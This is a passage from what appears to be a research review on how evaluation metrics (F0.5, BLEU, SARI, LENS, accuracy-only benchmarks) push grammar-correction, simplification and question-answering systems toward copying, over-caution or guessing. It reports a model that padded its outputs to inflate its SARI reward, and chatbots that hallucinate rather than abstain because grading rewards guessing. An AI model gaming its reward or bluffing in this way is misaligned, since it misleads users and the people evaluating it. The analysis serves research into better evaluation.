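With $\alpha = 1$ and full coverage, the left side of the example is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, which equals the right side. With any larger penalty, the program should hold back even if the references contained every valid correction. The organisers therefore asked for some caution by choosing F0.5, and only the caution that comes from missing references is a result of undervaluing correct work.

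The condition simplifies the real scorer by assuming that annotators never overlook a mistake or choose to leave it. In Bryant and Ng's example sentence, which contains "a vital important role", one of the ten annotators changed nothing. Where a reference keeps the mistake, a program is not penalised for keeping it too, so the real incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected is stronger. The condition also gives credit for text that a program rightly leaves alone, whereas F0.5 counts only edits. The conclusion is the same under F0.5. If a program scores 0.40, an edit raises its expected score only if the chance of a match is above about 32%, and the edit in the example has an 18% chance with low coverage and a 60% chance with full coverage.

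### Whether the scores caused the caution

Choshen and Abend compared 15 programs with one of the official annotators. The annotator changed six words in each of 36 sentences, and no program changed that many in more than five sentences. Choshen and Abend report that differences between humans and programs were often tenfold.

The gap in the total number of edits was smaller. Recall divided by precision equals $S/G$, the ratio of a program's edits to an annotator's, so we can calculate that ratio from the published 2014 results. The median program made 43% as many edits as the official annotator who made fewer, and Cambridge's made 79% as many. Nara's, which is missing from Choshen and Abend's list, made 42% more than that annotator and finished ninth of 13.

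Both official annotators made fewer edits than the average of Bryant and Ng's ten annotators, so the human standard was not unusually demanding. Some of the official annotators' edits may have been optional, since the two agreed only moderately about which words needed correction. But Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *CLEME* that only 7.7% of an annotator's edits fell in places where none of the other nine had changed anything. So at least one other annotator would probably also have changed most of the text that the official annotators corrected and the programs left alone.

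#### Training data as a rival explanation

The training essays that the organisers supplied contain one marked error in every 26 words. In the 2014 test essays, one annotator marked an error in every 13 words and the other in every 9. A program that corrected the test essays at the training rate would make about 1,170 edits, or 49% as many as the first annotator and 35% as many as the second. The median program made 43% and 31% as many. Imitation of the training essays could therefore explain most of this shortfall, without any influence from the score. The close match may be partly coincidence, because many teams also used other data.

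Imitation can also make a program too cautious, even when its training data are accurate. Suppose 20% of annotators would leave a phrase alone and the other 80% would divide evenly among ten corrections. Each correction then has a probability of 8%, so leaving the phrase alone is the most likely response. A program that has learned these probabilities perfectly and outputs the most likely response will change nothing, even though most annotators would have corrected the phrase. The effect is strongest for mistakes that can be corrected in many ways. Low coverage also discourages correction most for these mistakes, so the two causes are hard to tell apart from a program's outputs.

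The rarity of mistakes has a similar effect. Even in the heavily marked test essays, most words need no change, so a program without strong evidence of a mistake is usually right to leave the text alone.

#### Re-ranking with more references

No corpus had enough references to retrain a program against many of them, so Choshen and Abend used oracle re-ranking. For each sentence, they took 100 candidate corrections from one of the leading 2016 programs and selected the one with the highest F-score against one to ten references. As the number of references grew, the selected candidates changed more words, but word order did not differ significantly.

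They argue that the number of changes should rise only where the text contains a real mistake and the list contains a valid correction of it. If any reference keeps the original wording, the re-ranker can keep it too. By this argument, the program could produce valid corrections that it had not chosen, and the re-ranker would not have chosen them either if it had used a score with few references.

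Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, provide further evidence that programs could produce good corrections they did not rank first. They scored programs against references that annotators wrote by starting from the program's own output, so that a valid correction would not lose credit for differing from someone else's. Programs scored 20 to 40 points higher than under standard scoring, and scores remained high for any of a program's top ten candidates. They also found that the lower-ranked candidates changed more vocabulary, so the programs could produce bolder corrections but ranked others higher.

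Neither study explains this preference. Re-ranking involves no retraining. The program may have ranked bolder candidates low because it had learned from lightly corrected essays or because it could not distinguish good ones from bad. Choshen and Abend conclude only that low coverage "may play a role in the observed tendency".

#### Differences between types of error

If low coverage causes the caution, programs should hold back most on mistakes that have many valid corrections. Choshen and Abend divided the average number of edits the 2014 programs made by the number the annotators made, for each type of error:

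| Type of error | Programs' edits as a share of annotators' |
|---|---|
| Singular or plural noun | 96% |
| Article or other determiner | 67% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 64% |
| Spelling | 54% |
| Preposition | 33% |
| Choice of noun | 28% |
| Punctuation | 20% |
| Choice of verb | 15% |

The pattern mostly fits. Bryant and Ng likewise found that annotators agree far more on noun endings than on word choice. Punctuation is an exception, because programs neglected it even though it offers few options. More frequent types of mistake received, if anything, slightly less attention, so the programs were not simply concentrating on common ones.

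However, mistakes with many valid corrections also tend to be harder. To add a plural ending, a program has to recognise a noun and its context, but to replace a badly chosen verb it has to work out what the writer meant. Ng and colleagues note that simple rules can handle subject-verb agreement, but that rules for wrong word combinations are much harder to write. Low recall on one type of mistake doesn't show whether that type is harder to correct, because recall falls both when programs fail and when their valid corrections are missing from the references.

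Choshen and Abend consider the scoring incentive a more probable explanation of this pattern than the frequency of each type. But they add that "even if LCB [low coverage bias] is not the cause for this trend", current scoring may help it persist. That weaker claim is well supported, because the incentive exists, some teams tuned their programs directly to the score, and at least one program had bolder valid corrections available. How much of the caution the score caused remains unknown, since the training data could account for a large part of it.

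### Language models that rewrite freely

General-purpose language models do not learn from these competitions' scores, and they often rewrite a whole sentence where an older program would change one word. Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of Really Good Grammatical Error Correction* that reference-based scoring tends to favour local repairs over better text overall, and that language models have made this weakness more obvious.

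Researchers usually validate a score by checking whether it ranks programs as people do. Choshen and Abend had warned that this check would miss the bias as long as all programs were equally cautious. Ryu, Jo and colleagues found evidence for this in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026). They used SEEDA, a benchmark with human judgments of twelve sets of corrections, and added two sets of freer rewrites, one by people and one by the language model GPT-3.5. Adding the rewrites lowered the correlation between the human judgments and ERRANT, now the standard edit-based scorer, from 0.39 to −0.58. Two unusual entries can distort this correlation, but the correlation between rankings, which is less sensitive to them, also fell, from 0.36 to −0.13.

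| Source of the corrections | Rank by people | Rank by ERRANT |
|---|---|---|
| Human, fluent rewrite | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Human, minimal edits | 5 | 13 |
| UEDIN-MS, a specialised program | 8 | 2 |
| Riken-Tohoku, a specialised program | 6 | 1 |

Both human correctors scored lowest on ERRANT, including the one who made only minimal edits, although people judged their corrections to be better. This supports Choshen and Abend's claim that programs can outscore people by attempting less.

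GPT-3.5 rewrites freely, which is also what we would expect if the older scores had trained specialised programs to hold back. But GPT-3.5 learned from far more text and is much more capable, so its free rewriting does not show that the older programs could have written the same corrections.

#### Scores that accept more corrections

Some newer scores keep the references but use them better. The usual method scores a sentence against one reference at a time and keeps the best result, so a program that repairs one mistake as the first annotator did and another as the second did gets credit for only one repair. Ye and colleagues' method, CLEME, divides the sentence into chunks and accepts each chunk if it matches any reference. It also fixes a flaw in how the usual method counts edits. In their example, two equally good corrections of "the technologies were" earn two matches or three, depending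 on how many words each annotator changed. On most sets of references, CLEME's rankings were slightly closer to human rankings than those of the older scorers, but it still rejects a correction that no annotator wrote.

Ryu and colleagues also tested two recent successors. CLEME 2.0, from 2025, keeps separate counts of the mistakes a program missed and the changes it should not have made. JELV 2.0, from 2026, uses a model to judge whether individual edits are valid, so it can accept edits that are not in the original references. Their own score, SURE, appeared in September 2026 and needs no references when it grades a correction.

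| Score | Correlation with people, original twelve | With the two sets of rewrites added |
|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.39 | −0.58 |
| CLEME 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| JELV 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| SURE | 0.93 | 0.98 |

JELV 2.0 still relies on references and edits, yet rewriting hardly affects its agreement with people. This suggests ERRANT's problem comes more from treating every edit outside the references as wrong than from counting edits.

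Ryu and colleagues trained a reward model, SURE, on pairs of corrections of the same sentence, some with minimal edits and some with free rewrites. Three language models chose the better correction in each pair based on grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning, and the researchers used 2,400 of the pairs on which all three agreed. When people compared a rewriting system with a traditional one, SURE's scores matched their choice 73% of the time and ERRANT's 40%.

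#### Unneeded rewrites and changed meanings

The case for marking down free rewrites is that many are unnecessary or change what the writer said. One crowd worker in Choshen and Abend's study turned the sentence about relatives who have "the same possibilities" of disease into "Relatives may also be more prone to similar diseases", which reads well but makes a different claim. A rewrite can also be less useful to a learner, who may not be able to tell which words were wrong. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* about feedback that improves the surface of a text without making the underlying grammatical problem clear.

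People often like rewrites. Ryu and colleagues asked four annotators to compare pairs of corrections. In the pairs where the annotators reached a consensus and only one correction was a rewrite, they preferred the rewrite 83% of the time. However, judging by the reported percentages, there were only 12 such pairs.

Faithfulness is also where SURE is weakest. In 47% of its training pairs, the language models judged the correction they preferred overall to be less faithful than the other. Some of these judgments mean little, because the models had to choose one as more faithful even when both were equally faithful. But on a separate dataset, SURE identified the correction that better preserved the meaning in only 54% of pairs, and in 73% of pairs where human ratings differed clearly. An older score, SOME, did so in 84% and 99%, but it was trained on that dataset.

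Ryu and colleagues use SURE only to grade corrections, not to train a corrector. Training a corrector on SURE's scores would discourage valid rewrites less, but might teach it to produce fluent rewrites that change the meaning. When they added rewrites to SURE's own training data, SURE became about two percentage points better at comparing rewriting systems with traditional ones, but two to four points worse at comparing traditional systems with each other.

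## Sentence simplification and metrics that reward copying

Sentence simplification means rewriting a sentence to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. It can help children, language learners and people with dyslexia or aphasia. A program can replace a rare word with a common one, delete a detail, or split a long sentence into shorter ones. In the late 2010s, leading programs changed little of the text and almost never split a sentence. Unchanged text scored highest on BLEU, the most widely used metric.

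### How BLEU and SARI treat a split

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts how many of an output's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference. If $p_n$ is the matching share of sequences of length $n$, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

SARI, a 2016 score designed for simplification, also looks at the original sentence. It averages three marks, for the words that the output added, kept and deleted:

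$$\text{SARI} = \frac{F_{\text{add}}+F_{\text{keep}}+P_{\text{del}}}{3}.$$

Each score is high when the program's choices match those in the references. The first two are F1 scores. The third is a precision score, so it does not count words that the program should have deleted but kept.

*Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) uses the example "He came back home and played piano". Its method splits this sentence after "home" and begins the second sentence with "He". Suppose the only reference replaces one word and does not split: "He went back home and played piano." In the table, full stops count as words, and SARI is computed on single words only, to keep the arithmetic short.

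| Output | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|
| He came back home and played piano. (unchanged) | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| He came back home. He played piano. (split) | 0 | 0.29 |
| He went back home. He played piano. (split, word replaced) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| He went back home and played piano. (word replaced) | 1 | 1 |

For the unchanged sentence, 7 of 8 words match the reference, as do 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 sequences of four, so BLEU is $(7/8 \times 5/7 \times 4/6 \times 3/5)^{1/4} \approx 0.71$. The split sentence shares no sequence of four words with the reference, so its score is zero. Real tests pool the counts over many sentences, so a score of zero is rare, but each such split lowers the score.

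SARI gives the unchanged sentence 0 for adding, 0 for deleting and 0.93 for keeping, which averages to 0.31. The split sentence scores slightly lower because it drops "and", which the reference kept. SARI therefore rewards replacing the right word far more than copying, but it gives no credit for a correct split when none of the references contains a split.

### BLEU against human judgments

In *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) gave four annotators 359 Wikipedia sentences to split. Two split as much as they could without harming grammar or meaning, and two split only where it made the sentence simpler. On average they split 72% of the sentences. On the 70 sentences that judges also rated, the unchanged text scored 94.63 on BLEU with eight references, and the human splits scored 73.03. The judges saw a much smaller difference,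 rating the splits 4.43 out of 5 for grammar and 4.70 for meaning, compared with 4.80 and 5.00 for the unchanged text.

Those eight references contained no splits, so references with splits might have solved the problem. Sulem and colleagues tested this by scoring six programs that specialise in splitting against the four annotators' splits. The table gives the rank correlation between BLEU and the judges' ratings. "Structural simplicity" means simplicity ignoring how hard the words are.

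| References | Outputs compared | Simplicity | Structural simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, from Simple English Wikipedia | 12 sets, some with splits | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.67 (p = 0.008) |
| Eight, without splits | The same 12 sets | −0.42 (p = 0.08) | −0.50 (p = 0.05) |
| Four, with splits | 6 splitting programs | −0.70 (p = 0.06) | −0.60 (p = 0.1) |

The p-values match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Because it also covers only six programs, the bottom row is weak evidence that BLEU penalises simplicity even when the references contain splits. That correlation was slightly positive, at 0.17, when the researchers compared individual sentences instead of whole programs. The evidence against BLEU is stronger with the references that developers actually used.

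### A program that mostly copied

In their other 2018 paper, Sulem and colleagues tested a leading neural program that had learned from about 280,000 pairs of sentences from ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia. It left 66% of the test sentences unchanged, although no reference for those sentences was identical to the original. They then added two rules that split sentences before the program processed them. Judges rated simplicity from −2 to +2, with 0 meaning no simpler than the original.

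| Output | Unchanged | Split, out of 359 | BLEU | SARI | Judged simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 0 | 94.9 | 25.4 | 0.00 |
| Neural program, first choice | 66% | 0 | 88.7 | 28.7 | 0.22 |
| Neural program, fourth choice | 3% | 1 | 79.9 | 36.6 | 0.31 |
| Splitting rules alone | 9% | 208 | 76.6 | 36.8 | 0.16 |
| Rules, then neural program, first choice | 7% | 0 | 58.9 | 30.3 | 0.68 |
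| Rules, then neural program, fourth choice | 0.3% | 17 | 57.7 | 31.9 | 0.50 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 0% | 0 | 69.6 | 39.5 | 0.83 |

The original text scored higher on BLEU than every real system and than the version people wrote for Simple English Wikipedia, but it scored lowest on SARI.

SARI still rewards keeping words, but less strongly. Among the fourth-choice outputs, the neural program alone scored 4.65 points higher than its combination with rules. Its higher score for keeping words contributed 4.69 points, while the differences in the scores for adding and deleting words almost cancelled out. The neural program partly deserved its higher SARI score, since judges rated its outputs 3.90 out of 5 for preserving meaning and the combination's 2.98. Among the first-choice outputs, where the neural program copied most, the combination scored higher on SARI.

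The combination of rules and a neural program earned high simplicity ratings largely by deleting content. In one test sentence, Rollo swore fealty to Charles, converted to Christianity and promised to defend northern France. The rules split it into three sentences, and the neural program then kept only "Rollo swore fealty to Charles." Judges gave this output the maximum score for simplicity but 2 out of 5 for meaning.

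The neural program's lower-ranked outputs also help to distinguish avoidance from inability. Its fourth-ranked outputs changed nearly every sentence, so it could make changes that it did not rank first. Judges found these outputs slightly simpler, but less grammatical and less faithful. Only one of the 359 split a sentence, so the program may have copied sentences and failed to split them for different reasons.

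Readers may also want fewer splits than critics of BLEU assume. *ASSET* (2020), a dataset whose human references combine several kinds of change, reports slightly negative correlations, from −0.06 to −0.13, between the number of splits in programs' outputs and three kinds of human rating, though bad splits by weak programs could explain this. In contrast, *Semantic Structural Evaluation for Text Simplification* (2018) found that the number of split sentences tracked judges' ratings of structural simplicity better than any score did, but the judges had been told to ignore difficult words.

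### Re-ranking with more references

Choshen and Abend repeated their grammar-correction experiments on sentence simplification. They collected about 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences and estimated that people would write around 2,636 different ones per sentence. Rare versions make up a larger share of simplifications than of corrections. Simplifications that at least one person in 100 would write account for only 14% of what people write, compared with 58% for corrections. Of 150 simplifications collected for one sentence, 126 occurred only once.

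Choshen and Abend calculated that a perfect simplifier would score only about 0.45 on SARI, and that adding references would hardly raise that score. SARI combines its references, so an output identical to one of them still loses points where the others differ. For their oracle re-ranking, they therefore used a variant that takes the highest SARI against any single reference.

They applied it to 12 candidates per sentence from the same neural program that Sulem and colleagues tested. The re-ranker left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. In about 21 cases, the program had produced an alternative that scored better than copying once there were more references. This fits the incentive described for grammar correction to leave text alone when references are few. But the count does not show whether the alternatives were good simplifications. It also does not show that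 a score caused the program to rank copies first, since the program had learned by imitating sentence pairs.

### Few splits in the training data

Those sentence pairs could explain the copying without any influence from a score. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that 83% of the words in the simple versions of Wikipedia sentences came straight from the originals. They write that an ordinary neural program trained on such pairs "learns to copy all too well". Splits were also rare, making up 6% of the Wikipedia training data according to a figure cited by Narayan and Gardent (2015) in *Unsupervised Sentence Simplification Using Deep Semantics*.

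They also compared five programs on the same 100 sentences, using BLEU with one reference:

| Program | Sentences split | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2010 | 80 | 37.4 |
| Woodsend and Lapata, 2011 | 63 | 42.0 |
| Narayan and Gardent's new program | 49 | 38.5 |
| Narayan and Gardent, 2014 | 10 | 53.6 |
| Wubben and colleagues, 2012 | 1 | 41.4 |

Three programs split more sentences than the human reference, which split 28, even though BLEU was a standard score at the time. Narayan and Gardent's 2014 program learned when to split from the Wikipedia pairs, and it split 10 sentences. Their new program learned which events tend to appear together in simple text, so it needed no examples of splits, and it split 49. The change in learning method increased splitting, even though the new program's BLEU score was lower.

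BLEU penalised splitting. When Narayan and Gardent ran only the splitting part of their program, BLEU fell from 49.85 for the unchanged text to 46.15. Running only the part that replaces words gave an even lower score, 44.29. Because BLEU penalised both operations, it cannot on its own explain why later programs replaced words but hardly ever split sentences. A better explanation is that splits were rare in the training data.

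### Attempts to bring splitting back

If too few splits in the training data were the problem, adding more should help. Sulem and colleagues applied their splitting rules to the simple side of the training pairs, added the results to the original pairs, and retrained an older kind of program that translates phrase by phrase. It split one of the 359 test sentences. When they also trained the part that scores fluency on split sentences, it split 33. Applying the rules directly to the test sentences split 208. This suggests that this kind of program has limited ability to split sentences, although the original pairs, which rarely contained splits, were still in the training data and may also have contributed.

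A larger change in the data had more effect. In 2017 researchers released WebSplit, a collection of over a million examples made for splitting. Sulem and colleagues report that a version of Narayan and Gardent's 2014 program trained on WebSplit wrote an average of 1.26 sentences per input. The original version, trained on Wikipedia pairs, had split only 3 of their 359 test sentences. Splitting returned even though the new task was still scored with BLEU. But the references now contained splits too, and the test sentences were different, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of better coverage of splits in the references.

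Training data can also limit how many times a program splits a sentence. In *MinWikiSplit*, Niklaus, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) argue that programs trained on another collection, WikiSplit, tend to produce exactly two sentences because every WikiSplit example contains a single split.

Changing the score has not clearly led systems to split sentences again. Zhang and Lapata used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined SARI, fluency and similarity in meaning to the original. They wanted to encourage more kinds of change, but Sulem and colleagues list their system among those that do not explicitly address splitting.

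### Language models and current scores

Large language models now dominate simplification, often working from an instruction alone, according to *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026). GPT-3.5 was already close to human writers in *LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022), where people rated simplifications of long sentences from recent Wikipedia articles. Given five examples, it scored 79.6 out of 100, compared with 81.6 and 81.9 for two human writers and 70.7 for an earlier specialised program.

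BLEU has become a secondary measure. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) still reports it, while warning that it penalises useful changes. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) looks back on a competition in rewriting medical abstracts, which used SARI as its main automatic score alongside human evaluation. Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify-This*, list four scores that researchers routinely report:

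- SARI.
- BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the output and the reference.
- The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word.
- LENS, a model trained on 12,000 human ratings.

The readability formula uses no references and gives better scores to shorter sentences, so it rewards good and bad splits alike. LENS judges splits better. Maddela and colleagues report correlations for pairs of simplifications that mainly involved splitting. These imply that LENS agreed with people about which simplification was better 67% of the time, compared with 57% for SARI and 47% for BLEU.

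But LENS can give high scores to models that often copy their input. Cohen and colleagues tested models with under a billion parameters and found that the prompts with the highest LENS scores often led a model to copy more than half of its inputs. One reason may be the ratings used to train LENS, in which people gave unchanged sentences 76.8 out of 100, more than they gave ten simplification programs.

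Some developers now train language models directly on SARI. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way, using one reference at a time, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the model copied a sentence that differed from its reference. Unchanged text had a SARI of about 0.25 in Sulem and colleagues' test, so a similar copy would receive no reward under this penalty. The model also often kept writing after its answer, which often raised SARI because the extra words matched the reference. The researchers cut the reward for any output more than five words longer than the reference, and the extra writing almost disappeared.

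An ordinary split into two sentences adds only a word or two, which the length penalty allows. Thorough splitting adds more, because each new sentence needs its own subject. In MinWikiSplit, Niklaus and colleagues' collection of sentences broken into the smallest possible statements, the split versions are about 28% longer than the originals. An output that much longer than the original would keep only about a third of its reward if the reference were as long as the original. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues do not report how often their model split sentences before or after training, so it is unknown whether its reward discouraged splitting.

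## Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Scores for grammar correction and simplification are too low for some good outputs because no set of references contains every valid one. Missing references matter less for factual questions, which usually have a single right answer. But a model that does not know the answer can also respond correctly by saying so, and most question-answering benchmarks give that response zero, the same as a wrong answer.

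In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were *hallucinations*, or plausible but false statements, and none of the chatbots *abstained* by declining to answer. The example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI. In the paper's explanation, pretraining cannot teach a model every fact, and grading then rewards the model for guessing.

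### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Correct spelling appears so often in the training text that the model rarely misspells a word, but a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. If the date is missing from the training text, the model cannot reliably give it.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item sampled will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. Suppose a model's training text gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further mentions from the same kinds of source would be of people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays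 wrong. Almost no country's capital appears only once, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

The exact result covers a simplified setting in which each question has one right answer that nothing else predicts. Let $s$ be the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, $N$ the number of examples, and $m$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With at least 99% probability,

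$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

In the birthday example, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves 18% minus $\delta$. The term $\delta$ measures calibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to its favoured responses and how often those responses occur in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

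A model could avoid these errors by abstaining on every unfamiliar person. It would then abstain more often than the writers of its training text did, so $\delta$ would rise to about 20% and the formula would no longer imply any errors. The model's limited ability therefore explains why it lacks the fact, but not why it answers anyway. It answers because it imitates people who mostly knew the dates they wrote down.

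Models often invent book and article references, although real ones tend to appear in many places, so the rarity of facts does not explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### When guessing pays

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but ordinary grading discourages it. Suppose the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns one mark and anything else earns zero, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even a randomly guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, compares two models with the same knowledge. One abstains whenever it is unsure, and the other always guesses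 and gets a higher score.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ marks and abstaining earns zero, then answering is worth

$$p - L(1-p) = p(1+L) - L$$

on average, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average mark at 60% confidence | Average mark at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
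| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A benchmark can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, as it should when a wrong answer loses 3 marks. Some exams for people also penalise wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with four choices, a penalty of one third of a mark reduces the expected score from blind guessing to zero.

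A penalty for wrong answers can change which system looks best. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. It took off four marks for each wrong answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 80% for answering, but did not give the products this scoring rule.

| Product | Right | Abstained | Average score with the penalty |
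|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |

Gemini's product led on accuracy because it almost never abstained. OpenAI's led once wrong answers lost marks, though its lead over Gemini's was not quite statistically significant. The penalised score also counted any answer not found in the documents as wrong, but the published counts imply that OpenAI's product would have led without that rule. CustomGPT.ai, which published the comparison, came last on both scores. Its product abstained most, which lost it many right answers without making it wrong less often than OpenAI's, so a penalty for wrong answers does not reward abstaining in itself.

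No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the grading rule in the question, for example by telling the model that a mistake loses three marks and "I don't know" loses none. How cautious a model should be to score best depends on the penalty, and a single model can adapt to different penalties if it is told the rule.

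### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining.

| How the benchmark scores an answer | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
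| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH | None |
| Multiple choice or equivalence to a reference | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| A program checks whether the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model rates the reply from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user, which could describe "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6. Language models used as judges in benchmarks can also accept wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

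*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same grading in four other well-known benchmarks. Two of them offer four choices per question, so blind guessing scores 25% on average, while abstaining scores zero.

But giving no credit for abstention does not always undervalue correct behaviour. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a long summary without commas, and there is rarely a good reason to decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise treats programming differently from factual questions, because an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might fail. The objection to giving no credit is strongest for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which require answers a model may not have.

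Some benchmarks reward admitting ignorance. In one from the HELM collection, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene where a bomb was planted, and the right answer to who probably planted it is that nobody can tell. But this benchmark is on HELM's safety leaderboard, and Kalai and colleagues reviewed the leaderboard for general capabilities.

### What happens when the grading rule is stated

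Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer guided by scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when a particular politician was vice president. With this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

In February 2026, the researchers ran this consistency check on four leading models. They first asked the questions without mentioning any grading rule and scored the answers both with no penalty and with a penalty of 1. Then they repeated the test with each rule stated in the question.

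| Model | Unstated, $L=0$ | Unstated, $L=1$ | Stated, $L=0$ | Stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
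| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With no stated rule and no penalty, the score is plain accuracy. The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who kept only methods that raise it would have rejected the check. Yet the check also reduced the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

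The second column shows that adding a penalty reversed that result in favour of the check, even when the models were not told about the penalty. When they were told, all four models scored higher even without the check.

The third column shows the check raising accuracy, but under this rule the researchers told the models always to give their best guess. They therefore changed the method so that a model chose the better of its two answers. Because the models never abstained, the gain shows only that comparing two answers can improve accuracy.

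The experiment shows that developers would reject a method that reduces guessing if they judged it by accuracy scores alone. The researchers did not train any model, so the results do not show that earlier training on benchmarks caused the guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the preprint, similarly says that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations but encourage developers to build models that guess. Developers might also reject the consistency check because it requires several responses to each question, which the scores do not take into account.

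Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with an instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with an instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When neither model is told to guess, the older o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini does slightly better. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

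People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a test that includes such instructions may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

### Whether models can know when to abstain

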